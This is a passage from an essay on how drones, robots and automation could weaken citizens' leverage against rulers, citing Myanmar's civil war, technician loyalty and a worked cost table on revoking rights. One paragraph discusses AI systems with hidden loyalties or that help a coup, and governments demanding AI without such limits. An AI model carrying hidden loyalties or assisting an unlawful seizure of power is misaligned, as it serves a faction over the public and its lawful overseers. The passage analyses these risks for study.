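Cheap drones can help poorly funded rebels as well as governments. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance groups adapted commercial drones to attack the army, and in late 2023 they used them in an offensive that captured many outposts and towns. The army, which had more money, caught up by buying more drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China, and by 2025 it had retaken several of the towns.

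Noah Smith expected robots to make rulers safe from armed revolt, but Myanmar suggests that they would not be entirely safe. Even so, armed revolt is a poor replacement for the nonviolent uprisings that machines would make harder. Violent campaigns succeeded half as often as nonviolent ones in Stephan and Chenoweth's data, and much less often than that since 2010. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, found that violent uprisings also lasted about two and a half times as long on average. Most people who would join a march will not join a guerrilla army, and those who do give the government an excuse for harsher repression.

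In an automated economy, rebels would have less money for drones, while the government could take drones directly from the factories. A foreign government might arm the rebels, but they would then depend on it. Automated production also needs power lines, cables and cooling, which are hard to defend everywhere. Rebels who could not take the capital might still make the economy unprofitable, and a ruler might offer them concessions to stop. That would be a form of bargaining, but it would favour those best able to cause damage, and the elderly or the sick could not take part in it.

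### The people who run the machines

Robots also have operators, mechanics and designers, who can refuse to take part, as soldiers can. In Ukraine, a person still steers or supervises nearly every armed machine. A government that sent such machines against a crowd today would need their pilots to cooperate. Distance might make the pilots more willing, since they would not have to face the crowd and protesters could not appeal to them in person. But like other soldiers, they would live in the country and have relatives there.

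This protection weakens as machines become more autonomous, for reasons mostly unrelated to the wider economy. A regime that needs 200,000 soldiers has to recruit fairly ordinary young men. If it needs 2,000 technicians, it can choose them for loyalty, pay them extremely well and watch them closely. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, in *The "dictator's endgame"*, compared Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989, and concluded that armies defend a dictator when their commanders' safety and income depend on his survival. A regime can arrange this much more cheaply for a small staff than for an army.

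Designers can decide in advance which orders a machine will follow. Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no one person controls all of them. In principle, a machine that always refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might panic or obey. But the government is the customer, and the Pentagon has already fought Anthropic over limits on the use of its AI. A ruler planning to break the law would have good reason to demand machines without such limits, so people would need to secure the limits while courts and legislatures could still refuse that demand.

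### The price of taking rights back

A ruler who can fight foreign wars with machines gains less by respecting his people's rights. If he can use machines against his own people, he would also lose or spend less by taking those rights away. This second change could matter more in countries where people already have rights.

In the invented example, the ruler can gain at most 2 billion by abolishing the rights. Doing so would cost him 2 billion for guards and 3 billion through strikes and slow work. It would also create a risk that his forces would change sides, which he counts as a cost of another 2 billion. The total of 7 billion exceeds the gain, so he leaves the rights in place. The table shows how the total changes, in billions, if he no longer needs willing soldiers for war.

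| Forces at home | Does production need people? | Guards | Lost output | Risk of refusal | Total cost | Does he revoke rights to save 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | No |
| Machines | Yes | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | No |
| Human | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Machines | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

With these numbers, rights survive as long as the ruler needs either human enforcers or human workers. Rights in an oil state might be in danger sooner. If strikes would cost the state only 1 billion, machine enforcers alone would bring the total cost of revoking rights down to 1.5 billion, and revoking them would pay.

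The example treats a state as one calculating ruler, but a democracy has many officials who would each have to be persuaded or removed. It still helps explain why rights survived when mass armies shrank. To take those rights away, a state would have had to send police and soldiers against their own relatives, and its economy depended on both groups. Both obstacles existed whether or not the state needed soldiers to fight abroad.

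Repression can become easier without anyone intending it. A democratic government might, with the approval of most voters, buy patrol robots to guard a border and surveillance software to catch burglars. Even if it never used either against a protest, the next government would inherit them.
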